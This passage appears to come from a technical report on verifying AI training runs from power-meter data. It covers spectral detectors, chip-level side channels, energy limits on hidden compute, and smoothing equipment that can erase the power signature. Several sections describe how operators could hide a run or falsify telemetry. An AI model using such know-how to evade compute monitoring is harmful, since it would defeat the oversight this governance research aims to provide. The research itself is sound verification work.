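The same sampling error could produce a false sign of training. At 30 reports a second, an oscillation at 29 or 31 Hz would look like a 1 Hz cycle, and the reference P-class filter would leave roughly 40% of its amplitude. A record with 60 reports a second would distinguish the two, because a true 1 Hz cycle would stay at 1 Hz and the false one would appear at 29 Hz. The risk also depends on the device. In laboratory tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, the commercial PMU's output at 30 reports a second did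 not show a 27 Hz oscillation.

### Side frequencies at 59 and 61 Hz

In the spectrum of a current waveform, a 1 Hz training cycle appears as small components on either side of the mains frequency. Suppose the current's average height is I, and training makes the height vary smoothly by a fraction m above and below that average once a second. On a 60 Hz grid, the current at time t is:

I × [1 + m × cos(2πt)] × cos(2π × 60t)

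Multiplying this out gives three steady waves:

I × cos(2π × 60t) + (mI/2) × cos(2π × 59t) + (mI/2) × cos(2π × 61t)

If a site's power moves between 34 and 46 MW around an average of 40 MW, and the voltage stays constant, m is 0.15. The components at 59 and 61 Hz are then each 7.5% as large as the one at 60 Hz. A training cycle with sharp edges adds further pairs, such as 57 and 63 Hz.

An analyst needs at least a second of continuous waveform, and preferably much more, to separate 59 Hz from 60 Hz. A power-quality monitor that works in 0.2-second blocks merges the components at 59, 60 and 61 Hz. Calculating power from the voltage and current first is often simpler, because the training cycle then appears at 1 Hz.

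Side frequencies are evidence of a varying load, but the variation need not come from the computing. In 2017, measurements at a Meta data centre showed components at 49 and 71 Hz, 11 Hz either side of the 60 Hz mains frequency. Fan and colleagues infer that the data centre's power was oscillating at 11 Hz. An earlier investigation had found that the voltage control in the servers' power supplies was a major cause.

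### Harmonic distortion

Harmonics are components of current or voltage at whole multiples of the mains frequency, such as 180 and 300 Hz on a 60 Hz supply. They arise when equipment draws current that does not follow a smooth wave. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) lists several sources in data centres, including server power supplies, the converters in backup systems and variable-speed drives for cooling.

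Total harmonic distortion (THD) combines the harmonics into one number. For current, it is √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) ÷ I₁, where I₁ is the component at the mains frequency and the others are its harmonics. If the only harmonics are 4% and 3% as large as I₁, THD is 5%. Training servers and web servers could have the same THD because their power supplies are similar. The side frequencies at 59 and 61 Hz are not harmonics, so they do not belong in the sum.

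Training could still affect THD indirectly. Many power supplies distort the current more at light load, so distortion may rise during each pause in computing. Only a monitor that saved several values a second would show this, and its power readings would show the cycle more directly.

Harmonic measurements are mainly used to protect equipment and assign responsibility for distortion. IEEE 519-2022 makes the grid owner responsible for limiting voltage distortion and the customer responsible for limiting current distortion. In the Missouri case in which Eubanks testified, an expert for the state's consumer advocate proposed that large customers report their THD every year, partly so that they would pay for any harm to the grid. Eubanks shared the concern about harmonics but found the scope of the proposed studies unclear. An annual figure might help allocate costs, but it would not help find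 a training run.

### Flicker

Flicker is a visible change in lamp brightness when the voltage varies repeatedly. The same change in load causes less flicker where the grid is stronger at the customer's connection, because the voltage moves less. Engineers express this strength as short-circuit strength, in megavolt-amperes (MVA).

For a small change in load, the relative voltage change is approximately (R × ΔP + X × ΔQ) ÷ V², where R and X are the grid's resistance and reactance, ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in active and reactive power, and V is the voltage. If the short-circuit strength is 1,000 MVA and X is ten times R, a 12 MW swing from the 20,000 GPUs in the earlier example, with no change in reactive power, changes the voltage by (12 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ √(1 + 10²)), or about 0.12%.

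According to the reference curve in the international flicker standard (IEC 61000-4-15), abrupt voltage changes at 1 Hz reach the usual threshold of irritation at roughly 0.7–0.8%. The calculated change is about a sixth of that, so neighbours probably wouldn't notice it. It is also far too small to trigger a monitor that saves waveforms when the voltage drops by 10%.

Reactive power could make the voltage change larger. On the same grid, a simultaneous change of 3 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) would add about 0.3 percentage points, because each Mvar has ten times the effect of a megawatt.

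Faster swings are also more visible, since people are most sensitive to flicker at about 9 Hz. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) simulates an AI data centre in which about 40% of the load oscillates at 7 Hz, much faster than one iteration per second. Without corrective equipment, the short-term flicker level reaches about 2.6, compared with a planning limit of 0.8. This level condenses ten minutes of voltage changes into one number, so an arc furnace and a data centre could have the same level.

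### The dispute over distortion near data centres

In November 2024, Whisker Labs (2024) announced that its Ting sensors, which detect fire hazards in home wiring, would also measure harmonic distortion. Bloomberg then compared readings from about a million of these sensors with the locations of data centres. DatacenterDynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data centre activity. In an average US county, about 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly reading above the 8% distortion threshold. The share was more than four times as high in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres.

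Grid operators and electricity suppliers questioned the analysis and said their own measurements were within industry standards, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. In CBS News' *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*, the Chicago area's utility, ComEd, responded to Whisker Labs' claim that 40% of Chicago homes had distorted power. ComEd objected that the industry does not recognise many of Whisker Labs' metrics and that the sensors measure signals inside homes instead of on the grid. It also complained that Whisker Labs had refused to share its methods or original data.

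Whisker Labs' chief executive, Bob Marshall, told CBS News that the company could not say what caused the distortion. He argued that it must come from the grid because it affects particular communities. That pattern suggests a cause that neighbouring homes share, but does not show that the cause is a data centre.

The 50-mile figure is weak evidence by itself, because many data centres are near large cities, where there are also many people and sensors. It would be fairer to compare it with the share of all sensors that are within 50 miles. The Loudoun comparison avoids part of this problem by using the share of sensors affected in each county. But counties also differ in their grid equipment, solar panels and electric cars, and DatacenterDynamics notes that the last two can contribute to harmonics. Uptime Institute's *Are data centers to blame for power quality issues?* (2025) makes the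 same objection about correlation and adds that many data centres measure and correct their own power quality.

Measuring harmonic current on a data centre's own feed would be a better test. If the current rose and fell with the voltage distortion in nearby homes, that would be much stronger evidence that the site's electrical equipment was causing the distortion. It would not show whether the site's servers were training a model.

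*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) looks for effects of AI itself by comparing areas near AI companies' data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of new models. It estimates that AI activity worsens power quality and adds 0.5–1 outage a year near the data centres. But the study had verified training information for only four models and relied mainly on release dates, which normally come after the main training run has ended. Its estimates cover whole areas over long periods and cannot show what any one site was computing.

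## How reliably can a detector find training in a facility's power trace?

In simulations, a detector published in October 2026 identifies at least 96% of five-minute power records that contain a large training run, with false alarms in 1% of records from sites without one. Kimpson and colleagues designed it for inspectors checking whether a data centre that claims to serve AI models is running a large training job instead. They had no recordings from a real site with many GPUs, so they used mathematical models to simulate both the training and serving loads.

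### The simulated training load

Ko and Zhu (2025) developed the training model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study whether AI data centres could cause oscillations across large power grids. Each run has its own iteration frequency.

| Setting | Value | Ko and Zhu's basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration frequency | 0.5–1.5 Hz | Grid reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz |
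| Typical variation in iteration length | 10% | Published variation in how busy GPUs are |
| Share of each iteration spent computing | 55–80% | Published profiles of GPU activity |
| Average drop in power during the exchange | 30% | Published measurements |
| Largest run's share of the AI load | 90% | Their own estimate, after talking to data-centre developers |

The simulated 30% drop is much smaller than the fall from near full power to near idle in Choukse and colleagues' trace, so the size of the drop may make training harder to find in the simulation than in practice. The simulation's frequency range is more favourable to the detector. Choukse and colleagues describe some iterations lasting tens of seconds, and the most common rhythm at Dominion's data centre in Virginia was 0.2 Hz.

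Ko and Zhu could not test the model against facility measurements because operators keep that data private. They found its output similar in shape to public traces, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them it matched their own experience.

Kimpson and colleagues used this model to simulate a data centre with one large training run, which accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The comparison site has the same eight small jobs but serves AI models in place of the large run. A false alarm therefore means the detector reported a large run at a site that had only small ones.

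The simulation uses the wattages of a single accelerator board, with at most 850 W for the AI work and a constant 250 W for everything else. If a 100 MW site had the same proportions, the large run would produce an average swing of about 21 MW, compared with the 10–15 MW that Dominion measured. Ko and Zhu's grid simulations treat 80% of a site's power as constant, which would reduce the swing to about 5 MW. Constant power makes little difference to the detector, which subtracts the average first. Cooling equipment or other machines whose power varied near 1 Hz would make the training cycle harder to find.

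### The simulated serving load

Ko and Zhu left AI serving out of their model because they considered it small, intermittent and usually run on separate equipment. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built their own model, in which serving draws half its peak power on average.

Most of the variation around that average represents writing answers. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the model represents this work as random fluctuation between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with no dominant frequency and a standard deviation of 40% of peak power. The size of the fluctuation also changes over about five seconds, to represent the uneven work that different requests create in mixture-of-experts models. Pulses lasting a tenth of a second represent reading new prompts. They arrive at random, on average every 12.5 seconds.

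Kimpson and colleagues made this load noisy on purpose. It has more power than training in the frequency range the detector searches, but no narrow spectral line. They chose the fluctuation sizes themselves and did not check them against measurements. *From Servers to Sites* generates serving loads from measured traces, and those loads could provide a more realistic comparison.

The power draw of a large serving site would probably vary proportionally much less than the simulated load, which represents a single serving system. If a site ran 100 such systems independently, the total would vary by about 4% of peak power instead of 40%. Less noise should make a large training run easier to find, but it would also expose small training and fine-tuning jobs, whose weak lines the noisy serving load largely hides. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also find the lines of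 permitted small jobs, and that it cannot measure a job's size.

### Why the iteration frequency drifts

Random differences between iterations widen the spectral line but leave its centre in place. With the 10% variation in Ko and Zhu's model, a line at 1 Hz is about 0.06 Hz wide. The line moves only when the whole run speeds up or slows down for a while.

Such slowdowns are common. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that slow workers made 42.5% of jobs at least 10% slower in five months of records from a ByteDance training cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512–1,024 GPUs had components that slowed down without failing. Those jobs took 35% longer on average. If every iteration of a 1 Hz run took 35% longer, its line would move to 0.74 Hz.

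These figures show that an analyst can't know a run's frequency in advance, but they are weaker evidence that the frequency changes much within five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues note that slowdowns in the ByteDance cluster tended to last for the whole job, while other research found some that lasted from tens of seconds to hours. The 0.2 Hz rhythm at Dominion's data centre also drifted at some times and held steady at others.

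In the simulation, each iteration's frequency deviation is 98% of the previous one plus a small random change, so a disturbance fades over about 50 iterations. Kimpson and colleagues tested typical deviations from 0 to 1.5 Hz. The upper end is extreme because no run in the model starts at a frequency above 1.5 Hz.

### How the detector follows the line

The detector first divides a five-minute record into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces, starting 8 seconds apart. It calculates the spectrum of each piece between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in 23 bins that are each 0.0625 Hz wide. Longer pieces would give finer bins, but a spectral line that drifts in frequency would blur across them.

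The detector then calculates each bin's contrast, ln(power in the bin ÷ median power of the 23 bins). A bin with the median power has a contrast of 0, and one with 20 times as much has a contrast of about 3. The detector compares bins only within the same piece, so a gradual rise in the site's total power does not look like a line.

The detector then looks for a path through the 36 spectra that stays on high-contrast bins without jumping around. It adds up the contrasts along the path, subtracts 1 for every bin that the path moves up or down, and divides the result by 36. Here is a shortened example with invented contrasts for two bins and three spectra:

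| Frequency | First spectrum | Second spectrum | Third spectrum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9375 Hz | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

A path that stays at 0.9375 Hz has a total of 3.9, and one that stays at 1 Hz has 6.2. A path that starts at 0.9375 Hz and then moves up one bin has 3.0 + 2.8 + 2.9 − 1 = 7.7, so the detector chooses it. Its score is 7.7 ÷ 3, or about 2.6. Random noise also has bright spots, but they seldom line up, so a path needs many jumps to reach them, and each jump lowers its total.

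There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths through 36 spectra of 23 bins. The detector finds the best one without trying them all, by keeping only the best path to each bin at each spectrum. Sonar operators use this method, the Viterbi algorithm, to follow the sound of a ship's machinery, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that 1% of simulated records from the comparison site exceed it. One example record of serving alone scored 0.73.

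The score depends on how far a spectral line rises above neighbouring frequencies, not on its share of the site's power. A pump using 0.1% of a building's electricity could score as high as a training run if little else in the building varied near the pump's frequency.

### Detection rates

Kimpson and colleagues compared the detector with a simpler test that looks for the strongest peak at any fixed frequency. They simulated 200 five-minute records of each kind of site at each level of drift.

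| Typical drift of the iteration frequency | Detector that follows the line | Fixed-frequency test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The fixed-frequency test works well only while the line stays near the same frequency. The detector that follows the line still found 99% of runs at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, and its lowest detection rate comes from an unrealistically unstable run. Its advantage in practice depends on how much real runs drift within five minutes, which nobody has published for a large site.

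Kimpson and colleagues also checked how separable the simulated loads are, using a near-ideal test based on the average spectra of both kinds of site, which a real inspector wouldn't have. The test detected every training run at every level of drift. It is harder to establish whether real data centres resemble the simulated ones.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because it is based on two of 200 comparison records exceeding the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3% and 3.6%. At 1%, monitoring a site in consecutive five-minute windows would produce about three false alarms a day.

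To reduce these alarms, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows' scores. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 comparison windows that scored at least as high. They convert p to a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p) and multiply the factors together, and the monitor reports training once the product exceeds 1,000. If every window of a run scored higher than all 5,000 comparison windows, each factor would be about 35, and two windows would be enough to report training. A typical window without a large run has a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the monitor raised three false alarms.

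This calculation assumes that false alarms in successive windows are independent. A stamping press that ran at a steady pace all day would score high in every window, so watching it for longer would only strengthen the false conclusion that the facility was training a model.

These detection rates apply to operators who do nothing to hide a run. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguises required about two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

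### The minimum meter

The detector needs at least two readings a second, and each reading must average power over no more than half a second. Kimpson and colleagues varied the reading rate and the averaging time in the simulation. Detection stayed near 100% with 20, 10, 5 or 2 instantaneous readings a second, but fell to 33% with one. With one reading every two seconds, detection was no better than chance.

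At 20 readings a second, the detector found 94% of runs when power was averaged over half a second, but only 32% when it was averaged over one second. The table shows how much of a smooth swing each average preserves.

| Iteration frequency | Half-second average | One-second average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% |
| 1.0 Hz | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% |

The one-second average removes the line completely only at 1 Hz, but detection falls sharply across the whole range. This is probably because the average also suppresses much of the serving load's variation around 1 Hz and above. The slower fluctuations then stand out, which raises the scores of records without a large run and therefore the threshold.

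Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing. Half of the simulated runs cycle faster than 1 Hz, the highest frequency that this sampling rate can record correctly. A 1.3 Hz run appears at 0.7 Hz, which is inside the search range, so the detector detects the run but gets its frequency wrong. If the meter filtered out cycles too fast for its sampling rate before taking readings, it would need about 3.4 readings a second to keep the whole range.

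PMUs easily meet both requirements, but ordinary SCADA systems and billing meters are too slow. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) uses SCADA data for a different task, finding periods when AI data-centre loads are synchronised. Even a fast meter would fail to detect training if batteries or other equipment between it and the servers removed most of the power swing.

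### Other loads with a steady cycle

The detector recognises a regular power cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this with three more elaborate classifiers, which combined up to eight measures of the power record. All three separated simulated training from simulated serving perfectly. They then applied the classifiers to five loads that train no model:

- a program that does all the calculations of training but discards every update
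- a program that only calculates gradients
- an unrelated calculation that repeats in a loop
- a power controller that switches at 0.4 Hz
- AI serving that speeds up and slows down at 0.9 Hz as requests arrive in regular bursts.

Every classifier labelled each of these loads as training in at least 97% of records. Classifiers that were perfectly accurate on two kinds of load therefore still misidentified a third. Better statistics might distinguish some of these loads from training, but no method can distinguish two loads that produce the same power record.

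At least one of these false signals exists in real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle of 0.31–0.45 Hz in a single A100 GPU under varying load, which came from the GPU's power controller. The cycle disappeared when the GPU was idle or under constant load. In a large cluster, these cycles should largely cancel if each GPU's controller acts independently, but not if a single controller adjusts thousands of GPUs at once.

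Serving can also become regular when its requests are regular. Kimpson and colleagues give as examples servers under constant demand that only read prompts, and bulk jobs such as testing a model on thousands of questions. Wang and colleagues measured a regular serving cycle in which each repetition lasted about as long as the average request. A server that produces 50 pieces of text a second for each request would repeat every 10 seconds if answers were 500 pieces long, which is too slow for the detector's search range. With answers of 50 pieces, it would repeat once a second.

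Wang and colleagues measured single servers, and the power cycles of thousands of servers might cancel out. They also found that the timing of incoming requests affected the shape of the power trace more than any other factor. A public chatbot that receives requests at irregular times is therefore less likely to cause a false alarm than a company processing a long queue of similar documents.

Inspectors could list a facility's known machine frequencies and ignore matches, as gravitational-wave observatories do with interference from their own instruments, but they would need site access to make the list. A utility screening all its customers has an even harder task, and the study did not test offices, factories or any other customers. Its 1% false-alarm rate applies to simulated AI serving sites and does not predict how many alarms a utility would get.

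### Measurements at the chip

Sensors on or next to the GPUs provide stronger evidence than a facility meter, but someone has to install or read them inside the building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The tests covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and they tested the classifier on models left out of its training data.

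This probe does not register current variations slower than 34 Hz, so it can't measure a 1 Hz power swing directly. The classifier relies on faster patterns, most of them below 20,000 Hz. The clearest one appears when the GPU updates the model's parameters. Its arithmetic units then wait for memory, so the current becomes quieter. A facility meter that takes a few readings a second can't record these patterns.

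In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors that NVIDIA already builds into its GPUs. They collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor was. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier was 98.2% accurate and mislabelled 3.06% of non-training samples as training.

One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, though not at the facility meter, because the classifier could combine power with eight other signals. Memory use, for example, can help separate training from serving even when the power cycle is too fast to see. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware to work against a dishonest operator.

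Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a model on permitted work and had it flag anything different. On one H200, the model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This method depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle GPU, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

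The same approach could work with a facility meter if inspectors could record all of a site's permitted work beforehand. A utility usually has no such record of what its customers compute, and at Dominion's site even the normal pattern changed several times within a year.

### Can total energy limit hidden computing?

A spectral line may show that a site is training, but proposed rules often set thresholds for the number of operations. A US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025. Since every operation uses energy, a meter might seem able to show how many a site has performed.

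Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy use only weakly limits hidden work on a GPU. They asked how much undeclared work a GPU could do without using more energy than its declared work might plausibly need. On A100 GPUs, they showed that the hidden work could be at least 41% of what the GPU could do at full speed in the declared number format. They calculated a worst case of 116%, which is above 100% because the GPU runs some number formats faster than the declared one.

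Energy use only weakly limits estimates of how many operations a GPU performed, because the energy per operation varies. Measured values ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within the 16-bit format common in AI training, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules because different data switch different numbers of transistors. A GPU that used 1,000 joules for calculations could therefore have performed between 457 and 909 trillion 16-bit operations.

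Idle power adds to the uncertainty because the A100 drew between 63 and 96 W with no declared work, depending on what it had just run. In the worst case, declared work occupies 42% of the GPU's capacity. Uncertainty about how much power that work draws leaves room for hidden work equal to about 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about idle power leaves room for another 26%.

Inspectors could tighten the limit by repeating the declared work on their own hardware, observing the GPU's clock speed and narrowing down its idle power. If they could also assume that any hidden work resembled one measured kind of AI calculation, the worst case would fall to 5.9%. However, Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of observing the clock speed from outside is ready for use, and repeating the work helps very little without that observation.

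These measurements came from sensors inside individual GPUs of one model. A meter at the grid connection also records cooling and power-supply losses, which would weaken the limit further.

The height of the spectral line does not measure the amount of computing, because GPUs that spend less of each iteration waiting do more work but can produce a weaker line.

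## Does power-smoothing equipment remove the pattern?

Power-smoothing equipment can remove most of a training run's fast power cycle before it reaches the grid. Slow cycles, checkpoints, starts and stops are harder to smooth. Operators install the equipment to protect their own electrical systems and to meet utilities' limits on power swings. Some of these limits still allow a cycle of several megawatts.

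### Limits on power swings

Utilities limit load swings mainly to protect generator shafts. ERCOT (2026) cites the Mohave power station in Nevada, where an electrical oscillation damaged a shaft in 1970. That oscillation came from an interaction with equipment on a transmission line, not from a customer's load.

In April 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues compiled the four limits below and described them all as preliminary. The last column shows how many H100s would reach each limit if each GPU's power abruptly dropped by 600 W at the same moment.

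| Grid company | Proposed limit | H100s in step |
|---|---|---:|
| American Transmission Company (ATC) | 25 MW from peak to trough above 0.1 Hz | 41,700 |
| ERCOT | No repeated change over 10 MW within 5 seconds | 16,700 |
| Long Island Power Authority | At 1–5 Hz, 10 MW in any two adjacent frequency bins and 20 MW in total; at 5–55 Hz, 3.5 MW in any two adjacent bins | Depends on the spectrum |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 16 kW in any 100 milliseconds; ±160 kW for faster oscillations | 27 |

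The 10–15 MW swing at Dominion's data centre in Virginia would meet ATC's limit but reach or exceed ERCOT's. Long Island's limits start at 1 Hz, so they would not cover the Virginia site's main frequencies of 0.2–0.7 Hz. Alberta's limit is by far the strictest. A smooth 1 Hz cycle of more than about 52 kW from peak to trough would exceed it by changing more than 16 kW in 100 milliseconds. Alberta's operator may adjust the figures after detailed studies of a site.

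The Texas limit has changed since it first appeared. ERCOT (2026) proposed in February that a load should not "repetitively" change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. It argued that even a modestly higher limit would let one load affect generators over a much larger area. A simple rule would also spare new customers a slow study of how their load interacts with nearby generators.

In April, Zhang and Rose planned to submit the formal rule change by the end of June (*Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, 2026). But on 19 June they were still inviting comments on new wording (*Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*, 2026). The new wording would limit power variation between 0.1 and 55 Hz to 10 MW from peak to trough over any five seconds.

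The June wording omits "repetitively". Read literally, it would also cover a single crash that cut load by more than 10 MW, because a sudden drop contains frequencies within that range. ERCOT may not intend this, since the same slides describe the original criterion as unchanged.

According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the Texas regulator approved a different kind of rule for large computing loads on 9 July, setting requirements for keeping them connected during voltage and frequency disturbances. Industry groups had questioned ERCOT's authority to impose such requirements on electricity customers, and could raise the same objection to a limit on power swings.

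Wider rules were also still being prepared at the end of the year. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reports that NERC and PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

Operators have their own reasons to smooth the load. Bizo estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs could briefly exceed its 132 kW rating by up to 20%. In the worst case, such overloads could occur millions of times a year, and manufacturers do not test electrical components for overloads that repeat so regularly. Backup generators are even more vulnerable. Their engines may wear out early or fail if a site's load jumps from about half of its design capacity to over 80% within a second and falls back two seconds later.

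### Filler computation

The quickest remedy to install is software that runs extra calculations on each GPU when the training job pauses. Choukse and colleagues built one such program, Firefly. It shares the GPU with the training job, checks activity about every millisecond and runs matrix multiplications when activity falls. Firefly could hold power at up to the GPU's full rating, and it slowed training by less than 5%.

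Firefly needs frequent readings because it has to start and stop quickly. NVIDIA's reliable power readings arrive every 100 milliseconds, too infrequently for Firefly to fill the dips in a 20 Hz ripple. Reading activity every millisecond occupies many of the server's CPU cores. A fault in the filler program can also crash the training job, which is a serious drawback when tens of thousands of GPUs depend on one another.

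Oracle's software uses a different signal, the time a GPU takes to finish tiny test tasks. The tests finish within tens of microseconds on an idle GPU but wait in a queue on a busy one. In Oracle's example, one measurement combines 100 tests with a time limit of 25 microseconds each, so it takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. Two measurements are enough to detect a change, which gives a reaction time of about 5 milliseconds.

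Oracle reports that it tried the software on real training jobs with minimal slowdown, but gives no figure for the slowdown. Its plot of smoothed power shows a synthetic workload. Oracle considers even a 5% slowdown too much for a long run, since a 100-day job would take five days longer.

Filler removes most of the cycle even if it starts 5 milliseconds late. Suppose the 20,000 GPUs from the earlier example each draw 700 W while computing for 70% of each second and 100 W while paused for the rest. Without filler, the spectral line at 1 Hz has an amplitude of about 6.2 MW. If filler restores full power 5 milliseconds into each pause, the amplitude falls to about 0.12 MW. The filler's power draw must also closely match that of training. If it is 5% lower, the total still swings by 0.7 MW.

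### Power floors in the GPU

NVIDIA's GB200 can smooth its power draw in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power, or floor, and the GPU burns extra power whenever the training work would draw less. Other settings limit how fast power may rise or fall, and how long the GPU stays at the floor after work stops. A cloud company can apply these settings without its customer's help, which Firefly would require.

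Choukse and colleagues tested a floor at 65% of rated power on a GB200 with an artificial on-off workload. When they then simulated a 90% floor on their recorded training trace, total energy use rose by 10.5%. This increase depends on how much time a GPU spends waiting. The table applies the same floors to the example GPU that computes for 70% of each cycle.

| Smoothing method | Average power | Extra energy | Remaining swing |
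|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 520 W | 0% | 600 W |
| Floor at 65% of rated power | 627 W | 20% | 245 W |
| Floor at 90% of rated power | 679 W | 31% | 70 W |
| Ideal filler up to full power | 700 W | 35% | 0 W |
| Ideal storage | 520 W | 0% | 0 W |

A 90% power floor adds about three times as much energy use for the example GPU as it did in the simulation, so the simulated trace is probably near idle for much less than 30% of the time.

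The GB200's power floor cannot be set above 90% of rated power, and its brief peaks can reach 110%, a ceiling the operator can't lower. Choukse and colleagues conclude that power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated level, so a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit on variation with this feature alone. However, the peaks last only about 50 milliseconds, and well-designed power supplies may keep them from reaching the grid. The remaining variation would then be about 10 MW, right at the limit.

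Frequent use wears out the GB200's power-smoothing feature, and a built-in counter tracks how much life the feature has left. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA engineers, call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle says the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use. Operators therefore have a reason to turn smoothing off when no utility requires it, and the load cycle would then return even if the training job stayed the same.

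### Capacitors in the power supply

Storage avoids most of this waste. It charges while the GPUs pause and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies something closer to the average. For a GPU whose power alternates between two levels, the storage needed for a perfectly flat supply is:

energy = swing × d × (1 − d) ÷ f

Here d is the share of each cycle spent computing and f is the iteration frequency. With a 600 W swing and d = 0.7, the average power is 420 W above the lower level. At f = 1 Hz, each pause lasts 0.3 seconds. The grid still supplies the extra 420 W during the pause, and the storage absorbs 420 × 0.3 = 126 joules. Over the next 0.7 seconds, the GPU draws 180 W more than the grid supplies, and the storage returns the same 126 joules.

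NVIDIA put 65 joules of storage per GPU into the power supplies of its GB300 racks, using capacitors that fill about half of each supply's volume. For the example GPU, this is enough to smooth the load swings only at frequencies above about 1.9 Hz. The table assumes an ideal controller that is programmed in advance with the load's rhythm and spreads the 65 joules evenly over each phase.

| Iteration frequency | Storage needed per GPU | Swing left with 65 joules | Total for 20,000 GPUs |
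|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 Hz | 63 J | 0 W | 0 MW |
| 1 Hz | 126 J | 290 W | 5.8 MW |
| 0.4 Hz | 315 J | 476 W | 9.5 MW |
| 0.2 Hz | 630 J | 538 W | 10.8 MW |

At 0.2 and 0.4 Hz, the two frequencies Dominion recorded most recently, the capacitors alone would leave at least 79% of the swing. Newer GPUs also swing by more than 600 W. In Bizo's worst case for a GB200 rack, power jumps by about 1.2 kW per GPU, which would require about 250 joules of storage at 1 Hz.

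NVIDIA's own measurements are more favourable. The company compared old and new power supplies in a GB200 rack while it trained a language model, and found that the new ones reduced peak power by 30%. It also says they largely eliminated the variations in input power, but gives neither the iteration frequency nor the size of the remaining swing. The lower peak does not show that the pattern was removed. Perfect smoothing of the example GPU would reduce its peak by 26%, from 700 to 520 W, and a larger reduction could come partly from removing short spikes above the rated power.

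*EasyRider* estimates that the GB300's capacitors can smooth only changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. This fits their published capacity of 65 joules, which could supply a GPU drawing about 1,080 W for that long. If so, the capacitors would suppress much of the fast ripple within the computing phase but smooth a 1 Hz cycle less than the table suggests.

### Batteries in the rack

Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for larger storage because it already contains the equipment that converts alternating to direct current. In their simulation, storage in the rack made the power drawn from the grid follow a moving average of the load. They did not build such a unit, and they warn that smoothing slow swings and full starts and stops would require a large and expensive one. They therefore recommend using storage for the regular cycle and GPU controls for the rarer ramps.

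Stanford's *EasyRider* describes a working 10 kW prototype. Capacitors and inductors remove the fastest changes, and a battery compensates for the slower ones. A hardware circuit detects changes in the rack's power, so smoothing doesn't depend on the training software. In tests, the prototype kept changes in grid power below 10% of its rated power per second.

The battery's effect on a regular cycle follows from its control equation. The share of a smooth swing that remains is 1 ÷ √(1 + (f ÷ 0.016)²), with f in hertz. Here is what it would do to the 12 MW swing of 20,000 GPUs, treated as a smooth wave:

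| Frequency of the cycle | Share that remains | Remaining swing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 Hz | 1.6% | 0.19 MW |
| 0.2 Hz | 8% | 0.95 MW |
| 0.045 Hz | 33% | 4.0 MW |

The last row corresponds to the dips every 22 seconds in the trace that Choukse and colleagues published. *EasyRider* was built to meet assumed limits on ramp speed and on frequencies above 2 Hz, so leaving a third of such a slow cycle is not a design fault. But a detector that searched below 0.1 Hz could still find the cycle.

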